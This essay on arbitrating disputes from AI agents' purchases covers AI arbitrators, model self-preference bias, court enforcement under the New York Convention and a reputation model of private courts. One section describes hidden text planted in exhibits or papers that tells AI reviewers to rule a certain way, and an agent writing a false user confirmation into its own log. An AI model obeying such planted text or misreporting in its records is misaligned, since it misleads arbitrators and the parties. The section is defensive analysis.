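Suppose the firm's purchasing agent and the AI arbitrator run on the same model. The agent reads "sensors for the harbour job" and orders ordinary sensors, and the firm claims against the provider. The arbitrator has to decide how a competent buyer would have read the instruction. The obvious danger is that it will read the words as the agent did and find nothing wrong. That error would favour the provider, and running the case again wouldn't expose it.

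There is only indirect evidence on whether an AI arbitrator would favor an agent built on the same model. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above those of other writers, even when people judged them equally good. Using a different company's model may not be enough to avoid this bias. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The models' scores followed a shared pattern that matched people's only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. The human graders barely agreed with one another on one of the measures, which makes their scores an unreliable benchmark, but three models from three companies are still less independent than a panel of three people.

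The AAA's rules require the human arbitrator to disclose ties to the parties, but not which company's model drafted the award. Requiring that disclosure would add almost no burden. If it showed that the arbitrator's model also ran one party's agent, the other party could ask for a different model, or for a person to decide the disputed interpretation without seeing an AI draft.

### Text planted in the evidence

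The evidence in these cases is mostly logs and messages that the parties' own software wrote. A seller could add a line to a product sheet, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to find for the seller. A person reading the page would not see the line. Some researchers have already tried this on scientific reviewers. In 2025, journalists found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to praise the work.

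The closest test took place in Microsoft's simulated market, where planted commands fooled GPT-4o but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may resist crude attempts well. But that test involved shopping, and a party to a large dispute has more time and more reason to find wording that works. An institution should convert every exhibit to visible plain text before a model reads it, and let the other side inspect exactly what the model received. The AAA's process lets parties check summaries, so they would catch a distorted summary but not an instruction that affected only the draft award.

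An agent that keeps its own log could also mislead an arbitrator in a subtler way, without hidden text. It could write "user confirmed that water resistance is not required" when the user had confirmed nothing. A human or AI arbitrator could believe this entry unless the record also contained the user's original message.

### Does the arbitrator have to be human?

French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch law both require an arbitrator to be a natural person, and in Scotland only an individual may serve. The US Federal Arbitration Act, passed in 1925, has no explicit rule on this. The law professor Amy Schmitz, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), notes that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to let a machine decide. But she considers an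 award doubtful if no human signed off on it.

California has gone further with a statute, signed on 30 September 2026, that forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) that an earlier draft would keep the AAA's AI Arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California. The final wording looks like just as much of a problem for the AAA, because its own rules refer to a preliminary decision by the model. The AAA can answer that its arbitrators decide everything afresh and delegate nothing. It may also argue that federal law overrides the statute. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis,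 told Bloomberg that a categorical state ban would risk that challenge.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so software that only sorts exhibits might qualify for the exemption, but software that drafts the award probably wouldn't. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

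Courts have said little so far about human arbitrators who use AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve lost an ordinary AAA arbitration before a human arbitrator after a ten-day hearing. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over Christmas and New Year. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He alleged that it contained facts not in evidence, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. He also submitted ChatGPT's opinion that an AI system had probably written the award, which is weak evidence because chatbots can't reliably recognise machine-written text.

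The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding any of this. According to Bloomberg Government, the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it into federal court on other grounds. Most domestic disputes over agents' purchases will also fall below that amount, so state courts will probably have to develop the rules. Horton doubts that one invented citation would overturn an award, since the federal statute lets courts annul awards only on grounds such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. But Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported in June 2026 that a Canadian court had set aside an award for over-reliance on AI.

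Businesses can still use AI alone for tiny claims if they don't need the result to count as an award. A seller can promise in its terms to refund any payment that a named program classifies as undeserved, and if it breaks that promise, the buyer has an ordinary contract claim. This is probably the best arrangement available for 20-cent reports. A sale as large as the sensor order justifies a human arbitrator, who should form a view of the disputed points before reading the model's draft.

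### Does the frequent customer have an advantage?

A provider that puts an arbitration clause in its terms may arbitrate hundreds of times, while most of its users will do so once. Critics have long argued that this favours the provider, because arbitrators want more work and the provider is more likely to bring it.

In a 2011 study, Alexander Colvin examined American Arbitration Association employment cases from 2003 to 2007, 1,213 of which ended in an award. Employees won about 21% of those 1,213 cases, and won significantly less often against employers that arbitrated repeatedly. They did worse still when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case involving that employer.

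Businesses that arbitrate repeatedly may do better for reasons other than arbitrator bias. In 2005 Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise pointed out that large employers often have internal procedures that settle strong complaints early, so the cases that reach an arbitrator are weaker. These employers also have better lawyers and more practice, which would help them in court too. A 2009 study by Drahozal and Zyontz of 301 AAA consumer awards found that consumers won something in 52% of cases against repeat businesses and 55% against others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger under another definition of a repeat business, but the study attributed it to companies settling the stronger claims.

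Colvin's finding about repeated pairings is harder to explain this way, though not impossible, since the employers with the most cases are also the most likely to meet the same arbitrator twice. Better evidence comes from the securities industry, where the parties choose arbitrators from randomly generated lists. Egan, Matvos and Seru examined about 9,000 cases and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Firms knew the arbitrators' records and customers mostly didn't, so firms were better able to strike unfavorable arbitrators from the list. This can favor firms even if no arbitrator is corrupt.

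The AAA's AI process closes that route, because the model selects the arbitrator. The random draw in Stone's draft protocol would do the same. But if a single AI system drafts every award, a company with 500 cases can learn which arguments succeed, an advantage that a user with one case doesn't have. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI Arbitrator and predicts an outcome from one side's submission. It could help a small business decide whether a claim is worth $2,500, but it could also let a large company rewrite its defence until the simulator predicts a win.

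These concerns apply mainly to users' claims against providers and large merchants. Two companies of similar size whose agents trade with each other are likely to have similar levels of experience.

### Thousands of identical claims

A defective AI agent may make the same mistake for thousands of users. On a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, McCormack and Hoffman discussed possible class actions over such errors. But many arbitration clauses ban class actions, and a user who lost $40 won't arbitrate alone.

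Lawyers responded to those bans with mass arbitration, the tactic that led Amazon to drop its clause. They file thousands of individual demands at once, and the fees alone can push the company to settle. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers after it refused to pay the AAA's fees for their claims. The tactic shows that companies that regularly use an arbitration provider don't always win, but it also lets lawyers pressure a company with claims that nobody has examined.

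Institutions have since changed their rules. JD Supra's *The AAA Enacts Mass Arbitration* describes the AAA's revised fees and its use of a "process arbitrator", who handles preliminary disputes for the whole group. The AAA also encourages the parties to agree to have the same arbitrator decide cases on documents. Lawyers who represent businesses, including those at Class Defense Blog, lobbied for further changes.

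AI arbitrators could make each claim cheap enough to decide on its merits, but the AAA's current version doesn't. If 10,000 users each lost $40, the claims would be worth $400,000 and the filing fees would come to $25 million. A service that charged $1 a claim would let all of them be heard, but it would also remove the threat of large fees that often makes a company negotiate. Users with good claims would still be better off overall, as long as somebody checks the decisions.

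Deciding one sample case and applying the result to the rest would be even cheaper, but it is legally risky. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a clause that sent disputes to the arbitration firm New Era ADR, partly because rulings in a few test cases would bind customers who took no part in them. An AI system can avoid that objection by reading all 10,000 files. But if it misunderstands the problem the cases share, all 10,000 people will lose because of that one mistake.

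### Who pays the institution?

The AAA promotes a private legal layer for agents' deals, and it also sells the arbitrations, the AI Arbitrator and the simulator that such a layer would make more popular. The people arguing for the idea may well be right, but they are likely to be optimistic about private arbitration and pessimistic about courts. In September 2026, Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that McCormack was leaving the AAA to run the judiciary business of Clio, an AI company.

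A more basic conflict arises because the company that writes the contract normally chooses the institution, so institutions compete to please companies. The worst example is the National Arbitration Forum, which handled huge numbers of debt-collection claims against American consumers. In 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued it for hiding its financial ties to the collection industry, and within days it agreed to stop taking consumer cases. The AAA has no comparable record, but it still depends on companies to name it in their terms. If sellers' agents offered standard clauses to buyers' agents, that dependence would increase, because no buyer would read the institution's name.

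Publishing results is the best check on an arbitrator. California already requires arbitration providers to publish the outcomes of consumer cases, and researchers have used such data to study repeat players. An institution that uses an AI arbitrator could also publish how often its human arbitrators reverse the AI's draft decisions, and whether the results change when it reruns old cases with the company's and the customer's names swapped.

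## When will courts at home and abroad enforce the award?

Suppose an arbitrator in New York finds that the German seller knew from the agents' messages that the sensors were for a harbour, and orders it to repay the $19,000. The seller refuses. Its money is in Germany, so the US firm has to ask a German court to enforce the award. The court would probably agree, because most objections the New York Convention allows are weak in a sale between two companies. Cost is a bigger obstacle, and it rules out enforcement abroad for nearly everything AI agents buy today.

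### From New York to a German bank account

The Convention also applies before there is an award. Under article II(3), if one party sues over something both agreed to arbitrate, the court must send them to arbitration if either asks, unless the agreement is void, inoperative or impossible to carry out (Haywood, 2024). If the firm had sued in Hamburg, the seller could have stopped the lawsuit by invoking its arbitration clause. *Contracting States*, on the Convention's website, lists 172 parties.

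Article IV requires the winner to file the original award and the original arbitration agreement, or certified copies, with a translation if the court needs one. The winner can file less in Germany, because article VII(1) lets it rely on local law where that is more generous. *International Arbitration 2025* (Nacimiento, Gayer and colleagues, 2025) says that German courts require only the award or a certified copy, usually with a translation of the part that orders payment. This helps when the "original" agreement is a file that two programs exchanged, although the court will still want to see it if the seller denies having agreed.

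The firm applies to the Higher Regional Court, normally the one for the seller's place of business. According to the advisory firm PSP, the application must be in German, but the claimant can file it without a lawyer. The claimant would need a lawyer for any hearing. If the seller asks, a claimant from outside the European Economic Area may also have to deposit security for the seller's legal costs, subject to some exceptions (Global Arbitration News' *Recognizing Foreign Arbitral Awards in Germany* (2026) discusses a case about a claimant from Belarus).

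The German court doesn't retry the dispute. If it finds no ground for refusal, it declares the award enforceable, and the seller can appeal only on points of law. The firm can then get an order that requires the seller's bank to pay it from the seller's account. The firm has to know which bank the seller uses, but German businesses usually print their account details on their invoices.

### How often courts refuse

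US courts rarely refuse to enforce international arbitral awards. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* describes a study of 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or annul such awards, filed in US federal courts between 2011 and 2019. The courts accepted a substantive objection in only 5.7% of contested petitions. The figure rises to 14.6% when procedural failures, such as a lack of jurisdiction over the loser, are included. For awards seated outside the United States, the two figures were 10.8% and 26.9%, perhaps because more of those losers had little connection with the country. In 59% of all petitions, the loser did not contest the outcome.

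A study of decisions from 74 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2020 found a much lower success rate. The winner of the arbitration succeeded in 73% of the 553 enforcement actions (Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration*). But the decisions came from a database whose editors choose cases that raise interesting legal questions, and it contained opinions for fewer than 10% of the 960 US petitions, so the 73% probably understates how often courts enforce awards. In China, courts fully enforced more than 90% of the foreign awards submitted to them from 2012 to 2022 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in China Between 2012-2022*).

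These cases show that courts take the Convention seriously, but almost none will have involved an award as small as $19,000 or a contract made by software. They can't show how a judge would react to notice sent to an agent's inbox or an arbitration clause that no person read.

### Which objections are serious?

A court can refuse enforcement only on the grounds listed in Article V, and legal or factual error is not one of them. The seller therefore can't reargue whether "harbour" meant waterproof.

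The software's lack of legal capacity does not give the loser a defence, because the Convention's incapacity defence applies to the parties to the agreement, and those are two companies. The objection would matter only if an award named the software or a wallet address as the party that had to pay, because a court would then have nobody to enforce it against.

An invalid arbitration agreement is a much more serious objection. The German seller would have difficulty raising it because the clause came from its own terms. But if the arbitrator had ruled for the seller, and the seller asked a US court to make the firm pay, the firm could argue that its agent had no authority to accept the clause. The court would probably examine that question itself. Courts in different countries can also disagree about the same award. In *Dallah v Pakistan* (2010), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce a Paris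 award of about $20 million because Pakistan's government had never joined the arbitration agreement. A few months later, the Paris Court of Appeal decided that the government was a party to the agreement.

When AI agents make the deal, the most likely objection to enforcement is lack of notice. Suppose the institution emails the notice of arbitration to the address the seller's agent used to negotiate. The agent files it with customer messages, nobody at the company reads it, and the arbitrator decides without hearing from the seller. A German judge could well conclude that the seller had no proper notice.

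UNCITRAL's *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards* (2025), a note by the commission's secretariat, proposed treating a message as delivered once the recipient could retrieve it from an address designated for this purpose, even if nobody read it. For parties who had designated no address, the note offered two possible fallbacks: an address "regularly monitored and actively used" by the recipient, or one the parties had regularly used in earlier dealings. It acknowledged that such phrases might be hard to apply. They are harder to apply to agents, because it is unclear whether an inbox checked by software counts as "monitored", and two agents that have transacted only once have no earlier dealings.

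The parties can avoid most of this trouble by naming in the arbitration clause an address that a person checks. The claimant should also send a paper copy by courier. Even then, a four-hour ruling under Stone's draft protocol would be defective if the loser had no time to present its case.

A court can also refuse if the panel or procedure was not what the parties agreed. Careless drafting could easily cause this, for example if the buyer's and seller's agents send terms naming different institutions, or if a clause promises a human arbitrator but a model writes the award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* reports that no enforcing court appears to have ruled on an AI-assisted award. The safest course is to record both companies' consent to any use of AI before the case begins. If an arbitrator decides more than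 the clause covers, for example by awarding the cost of removing the sensors when the clause covers only refunds, a court can usually enforce the part the clause does cover.

The remaining grounds pose little risk to the sensor award. German law allows arbitration of almost any claim about money, so the subject matter is not an obstacle to enforcement. Awards over consumer purchases are at greater risk. Article I of the Convention (*Convention done at New York June 10, 1958*) lets a country limit its commitment to relationships that its own law considers commercial, and some countries might not consider a family's holiday booking commercial.

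Losing parties often argue that enforcing an award would violate public policy, but this seldom works. They raised the argument in 44% of the 553 enforcement actions, and it succeeded in 19% of the cases where they raised it. For awards over agents' transactions, the plausible danger is a breach of sanctions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that in 2025 courts in Stuttgart and Frankfurt found that enforcing an award would violate EU sanctions law and therefore German public policy. An agent told to find the cheapest supplier could choose one under sanctions if nobody had given it the sanctions list. Public policy also gives EU consumers a second defence against an unfair arbitration clause.

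### Do messages between programs count as writing?

The Convention requires an arbitration agreement "in writing". In 1958 that meant a signed document or an exchange of letters or telegrams. Messages between two programs are quite like telegrams. UNCITRAL's *Recommendation regarding the interpretation of article II, paragraph 2* (2006) also encourages states not to treat the 1958 list as exhaustive. A 2005 UN convention on electronic communications accepts electronic data as writing if people can consult it later, and applies that rule to arbitration agreements under the New York Convention. But Germany had not ratified the 2005 convention by August 2026, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026).

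If the two agents exchanged an explicit offer and acceptance, a German court should accept the arbitration clause. Acceptance by conduct is riskier. The law firm GvW (2026) gives the example of a company that sends a written purchase offer containing an arbitration clause, which the seller accepts only by delivering the goods. That clause is invalid under Germany's existing law. Many purchases by agents have the same problem with the roles reversed, because the seller posts its terms at a link and the buyer's program accepts them only by paying.

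Germany plans to relax its form requirement for arbitration agreements. Under the draft that GvW describes, an agreement recorded in any form would be enough. The government presented its bill on 10 June 2026, and KPMG Law's *Germany is modernizing its arbitration law* says it would amend the current requirement, which still mentions faxes and telegrams. The change would help businesses, but Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Germany Proposes Minor Reforms to Arbitration Law* points out that the harder cases involve consumers, because German courts interpret "consumer" broadly and the reform would not change that.

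Even under a generous rule, someone has to keep the text of the arbitration clause. A hash attached to a payment can prove which version of the terms applied, but nobody can reconstruct the clause from it. If the seller deletes the document and the buyer's agent never saved a copy, the court will have no agreement to read.

### Electronic awards

The award may also exist only as a digital file. Most arbitrators still sign on paper, partly because some national laws require it or officials believe they do, according to a United Nations note. Article IV adds to the doubt because it refers to an "original" award and was not written with digital files in mind.

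On 6 July 2026 UNCITRAL (2026) adopted texts to make electronic awards and notices easier to use, including a recommendation on how courts should read the New York Convention and changes to its model arbitration law. The working group had approved a recommendation that courts should not refuse an award solely because it is electronic, and changes to the model law that would let an arbitrator issue an electronic award if the parties agree or neither objects.

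These texts answer the weaker objection to electronic awards, but they leave it to national law to settle how a court should check that an award is genuine and unaltered. A recommendation also doesn't bind a judge. Germany's reform would allow electronic awards with a qualified electronic signature, and the law firm Freshfields notes that either party could still demand a paper version. The sensor firm should ask for one, because a signed and stamped copy would cost far less than a dispute over file formats.

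Some online systems produce only a payment instruction to a digital wallet, which is unlikely to count as an award. Under UNCITRAL's model law, an award must be in writing, carry the arbitrator's signature, state its date and seat, and normally give reasons. Operators who want courts to enforce their system's decisions should produce such a document for every case, even if software has already moved the money.

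### Why the seat matters

The sensor deal has no obvious location. The buyer is in the United States and the seller in Germany, but the buyer's agent might run on servers in Ireland and the seller's agent on servers in Virginia. Either provider could move its software overnight. Working out where the two programs "met" would not help a court determine which law the companies expected to apply.

Naming a seat avoids that inquiry. The seat is a legal choice, so neither the arbitrator nor the servers have to be there. If the seat is New York, courts there can set the award aside, and a German court may then refuse to enforce it. New York law would also normally determine whether the arbitration agreement was valid, unless the parties had chosen another law for it.

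Under England's Arbitration Act 2025, which took effect on 1 August 2025, the law of the seat governs the arbitration agreement unless the parties expressly choose another law for that agreement. Choosing a law for the main contract isn't enough. If a seller's terms chose German law and a London seat, English law would decide whether the arbitration clause was valid. Under the UK Supreme Court's approach in *Enka v Chubb* (2020), German law would probably have governed the clause. The new rule suits automated contracts because an agent can check the seat in a single field and compare it with a list its principal has approved.

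If an online panel has no seat, the holder of its award can't easily show that the Convention covers it. The Convention applies to awards made in the territory of another state, and a member may choose to enforce only awards made in other member states. Many institutions' rules provide a way to choose the seat if the arbitration clause omits it. A protocol with its own procedure needs a similar rule to avoid this problem.

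### Would a court judgment work as well?

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to do for court judgments roughly what the New York Convention does for awards, but it has far fewer members. The European Union and the United Kingdom have joined it. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

Membership wouldn't guarantee enforcement either. The Hague convention requires a link between the dispute and the country whose court decided it, such as the defendant living there or the contract being due to be performed there. The place of performance doesn't count if the defendant clearly had no purposeful and substantial connection with that country. A seller whose agent accepted one order from abroad would have a decent argument that it had no such connection.

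For the US firm, the practical difference between an award and a court judgment is smaller than the treaties suggest. German courts can enforce American judgments under Germany's own law, and The Global Legal Post says they don't review the merits. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) puts the court fee at a flat €288, plus the cost of lawyers and translation, but says the process usually takes at least a year. An award should be faster to enforce, since Chambers describes award proceedings as shorter on average than ordinary lawsuits.

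Within the European Union, court judgments are easier to enforce than arbitral awards. The Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* (2024) explains that a judgment from one member state is enforceable in Germany without a prior declaration by a German court. A French company could therefore enforce a French judgment there directly, but would first have to apply to the Higher Regional Court to enforce a Paris award.

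The firm might also have done better to sue the seller in Germany from the start. According to Chambers, the court costs of enforcing a foreign award there are about two-thirds of those of an ordinary lawsuit, and the firm pays them on top of the cost of arbitrating in New York. Arbitration makes more sense if the seller has assets in several countries or its home courts are slow or biased. But the firm can't choose a lawsuit if the seller objects, because the contract contains the seller's arbitration clause and article II(3) lets the seller insist on it.

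### When enforcement costs more than it recovers

German court fees depend on the amount in dispute, and so do lawyers' fees unless the client agrees to something else. For an award of $19,000 (around €16,000), court fees and one lawyer's fees under the statutory scales total roughly €1,700 before tax. A hearing would raise the total to between €2,600 and €2,800. For an award of €1,000, the total would range from about €260 to €380. Seizing property adds little, since the European e-Justice Portal lists the bailiff's fee for attaching goods as €31.20.

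On those figures, even an award of a few hundred euros would be worth enforcing, and the loser normally has to repay the winner's statutory costs. But few German lawyers will read an American award, write to a foreign client in English and deal with an AI agent's log for a fee of €140. A foreign client will more likely pay by the hour. Let *A* be the award, *C* the cost of enforcing it, *R* the part of that cost that the court orders the seller to repay, and *p* the chance that the seller ends up paying. Ignoring the seller's own costs, which the firm would have to pay if it lost, enforcement is worthwhile if:

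*p*(*A* + *R*) > *C*

Enforcing an award might take ten hours of a lawyer's time at €300 an hour, €500 for translation, and court fees on the German scale. At those costs, a firm with an 80% chance of collecting needs an award of at least about €4,000 to make enforcement worthwhile. With a 50% chance, the threshold rises to nearly €7,000. The hours and hourly rate are guesses, but doubling or halving them would still leave the threshold far above the price of most things agents buy. In Forter's data, only 4% of agent orders were above $1,000.

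The sensor award is well above the threshold, at least once the firm has won it. A firm deciding whether to start a case should also count the AAA's fee, which is $2,500 even for the AI-assisted process, and the risk of losing. Many sellers would pay without a fight because they know a court would enforce the award and make them pay more. But that threat works only when enforcement would be worth the expense to the winner, so a seller that owes a foreign buyer €300 can safely ignore the award.

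### Would private rules keep the courts out?

McCormack and Hoffman warn that courts will impose unsuitable rules if the industry builds none. They base this warning on a comparison with ordinary online commerce. According to the American Arbitration Association's summary of their paper, online commerce became reliable because businesses developed legal and operating structures around it, with people involved in consent and enforcement. AI agents remove much of that human involvement, and the market probably won't produce a replacement on its own.

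Judges will clearly get involved, as they did in disputes over the online terms of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Law360's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends* reports that in April 2025 a federal court in New York refused to send some investors to arbitration, because they had signed up under the 2017 terms and had no notice of a clause that Binance added in 2019. In 2024 Ontario's Court of Appeal also upheld a ruling against Binance's clause, which required arbitration in Hong Kong. That would have cost many users more than they had lost.

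But these cases suggest that private rules would not keep courts from imposing their own. Binance already had a clause, an arbitration institution and a set of procedures, but judges intervened because they doubted that users had agreed to the arrangement or could afford it. Better records would have made those questions easier to answer, and a cheaper procedure might have changed the result in Ontario, but the court would still have examined both questions. Courts can also review an arrangement at the enforcement stage, where article V gives the losing party a right to raise notice and consent before a judge.

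It's also not obvious that judge-made rules would be as bad as McCormack and Hoffman expect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Hoffman himself observes that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, though the podcast leaves open whether this will be enough for AI agents. In the Binance rulings, courts applied familiar tests of notice and fairness that a careful lawyer could have anticipated. The American decisions that depended on the wording of a button are better evidence for the prediction of costly and inconsistent results.

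Legislators and international bodies can write rules too. The American statute that lets electronic agents form contracts dates from 1999, before companies sold AI agents, and UNCITRAL has made decisions about future work on automated contracting and disputes in the digital economy. Private companies can move faster and are better placed to standardise logs and contract terms. But arbitration is usually confidential, and its awards don't bind later courts. If most disputes about agents went to arbitration, judges would have fewer chances to settle how the old doctrines apply, and the uncertainty that worries McCormack and Hoffman could last longer.

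## How could a private court with no power of force keep traders honest?

A seller that owes a foreign buyer €300 can ignore an arbitration award if a court is the only threat. It may still pay if other buyers will refuse to deal with it until it does. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a mathematical model inspired by medieval trade fairs to show when that threat is strong enough. Historians dispute whether the fairs worked this way, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on it. The bigger worry with AI agents is that a trader with a bad record can come back under another name.

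### Why cheating pays

The model starts with two traders who meet once. Each can deal honestly or cheat, for example by shipping bad goods or by not paying for good ones. If both are honest, each earns one unit of profit. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, no real trade takes place and both earn nothing.

| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
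|---|---|---|
| Buyer is honest | Each earns 1 | Seller earns α, buyer loses β |
| Buyer cheats | Buyer earns α, seller loses β | Each earns 0 |

Suppose α is 1.5. If the buyer is honest, the seller earns 1.5 by cheating and only 1 by being honest. If the buyer cheats, the seller earns nothing by cheating too, but loses β by being honest. So the seller cheats in either case, and the buyer reasons the same way. Both end up with nothing, although each would have earned 1 if both had been honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

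### What a shared reputation can do

Cheating is less attractive to a trader who would lose later trades because of it. How much less attractive depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit from the next trade. It is close to 1 for a firm that trades all day and close to 0 for one that may never trade again.

The same two traders don't have to meet again for this to work. Suppose everyone knows how everyone else behaved last time, and all follow one rule: be honest with a partner who kept to the rule last time, and cheat a partner who broke it. A trader who broke the rule has to be honest in the next trade, and let the next partner cheat, to return to good standing. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that nobody gains by breaking this rule if:

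δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)]

A cheat is willing to accept the punishment if δ is at least as large as the first term, and traders are deterred from cheating if δ is at least as large as the second. If α is 1.5 and β is 1, the terms are 0.5 and 0.25, so traders stay honest as long as δ is at least 0.5.

All this fails if traders don't know each other's past. Theorem 2 covers the extreme case, where no two traders meet twice and nobody can find out what a partner did before. A trader's conduct today then has no effect on later trades, so everyone cheats every time, however high δ is. Two AI agents that find each other through a web search are close to this position.

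Collecting and sharing every trader's full history would have been very expensive for medieval merchants. They would also have had little reason to supply the information. A victim has already lost money and gains nothing by reporting the cheating, and a buyer who investigates sellers pays the whole cost of a check that mostly benefits other people.

### A judge who only keeps records

The paper's solution is a judge, the "law merchant", who can decide disputes but can't make anybody pay. Each trade has six stages:

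1. Query: each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has any unpaid awards.
2. Trade: each trader is honest or cheats.
3. Appeal: a trader can complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only after paying for a query in the first stage.
4. Award: if the complainant was honest and the other trader cheated, the judge awards the complainant an amount, J.
5. Payment: the loser chooses whether to pay. Paying costs the loser f(J), which is at least J and can be more, because some value may disappear when assets change hands.
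6. Record: the judge records any unpaid award and reports it to anyone who asks later.

Traders are supposed to make the query unless they have an unpaid award themselves. They deal honestly only if both have made the query and neither has an unpaid award. A victim complains, and a loser pays unless it already has another award outstanding. Theorem 3 says that nobody can gain by departing from this behaviour if and only if:

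(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left side is the value of all future honest trade. Each later trade brings a profit of 1 minus the query fee, and the sum δ(1 − Q) + δ²(1 − Q) + … equals the expression above. A loser who refuses to pay loses this value because nobody will trade honestly with it again, so it pays the award if f(J) is no larger than that value. On the right, α − 1 is the extra profit from cheating, and the award must cost the cheat at least that much. The award must also be at least C, or the victim won't complain.

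Suppose α = 1.5, Q = 0.1 and C = 0.3, and nothing is lost in payment, so f(x) = x. At δ = 0.9 the left side is 0.9 × 0.9/0.1 = 8.1, and the right side is 0.5. Any award between 0.5 and 8.1 times the profit from an honest trade will deter cheating, and the loser will pay it. At δ = 0.3 the left side is about 0.39. Deterring cheating still takes an award of at least 0.5, but the loser would rather leave the market than pay that much, so no award works. An award can work only if δ is at least about 0.36.

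The system can work even in quite bad conditions. In one of the paper's examples, it still works at δ = 0.9 when cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a query costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way.

The boycott is possible because only a trader who made a query can complain. Traders therefore check each other's records to protect themselves, and so learn whom to avoid. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, emphasises that a buyer needs to know only whether the seller has an unpaid award against them, not the seller's full history. Almendares suggests that a public blockchain, which shows every past transaction, is more than this purpose requires.

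### What the model leaves out

The judge in the model never makes a mistake, and if everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats and the judge never hears a case, so an award of 8.1 works as well as one of 0.5. Real disputes are often like the sensor case, where the seller shipped what the order described and each side can honestly think it is right. Honest traders will lose some of those cases, so an award far above the actual harm would drive good sellers out of the market. An award at the bottom of the range would leave victims with much of their loss. If β is 1, a victim who spends 0.3 on a complaint and receives 0.5 is still 0.8 worse off.

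For small claims, the award has to be larger than a refund. Suppose the buyer makes 5 cents in profit from an honest purchase of the 20-cent market report, and complaining costs a dollar that the buyer can't recover. Then C is 20, the award has to be at least five times the price of the report, and δ has to be about 0.96 or more. An agent that buys data hundreds of times a day might have a δ that high, but an occasional shopper wouldn't.

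Present-day arbitration also lacks the most important part of the system, because the institution doesn't normally warn a loser's next customer about an unpaid award. To make the system work for agents' deals, an institution would have to publish unpaid awards in a form that software can check. This would be cheap and would reduce Q, the cost of checking a trader's record, to almost zero.

### When the judge takes bribes

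A judge who controls everyone's record could abuse that power. In a second version of the model, the judge can demand a bribe from an honest trader and threaten to report a false unpaid award if the trader refuses. The trader's best response is to refuse and sit out one trade. Anyone who pays once can expect the judge to demand up to α − Q every time, which is the most a trader could get from that trade by cheating. When traders refuse, the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses the fee for that trade.

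Theorem 4 shows that this response holds up if the earlier condition is met and:

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

This condition rules out a trader who would prefer to pay a small bribe, cheat the next partner and leave the market. At δ = 0.9 the right side is 8.2, so an α of 1.5 satisfies it. Traders have to care more about future trade when the judge can be bribed. With α = 1.5, δ has to be at least 0.61, compared with 0.36 when the judge is honest.

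Milgrom and colleagues thought a different bribe would be harder to prevent, and they didn't solve it. A trader who hadn't paid an award could pay the judge to hide that, cheat someone else, refuse to pay that award too, and share the proceeds with the judge. A public list of unpaid awards would help, because a winner could see that its award was missing and complain openly. The list wouldn't help if the judge took a bribe to decide the case a certain way.

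### Disposable names

Each trader in the 1990 model has one name for life, whereas a company can give an AI agent a new account in minutes. The model needs an extension to cover this, which is not in the 1990 paper. Suppose a cheat can return under a clean name at a cost of E, payable at once. After losing a case, it can either pay the award or pay E and start again. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so awards that cost more than E go unpaid. The condition becomes:

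min[E, (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)] ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

With the numbers above, E has to be at least 0.5. If E is 2, the range of awards that work at δ = 0.9 shrinks from 0.5–8.1 to 0.5–2. If E is 0.01, no award works. More frequent trade can't fix that, because it raises δ but doesn't make a new name more expensive.

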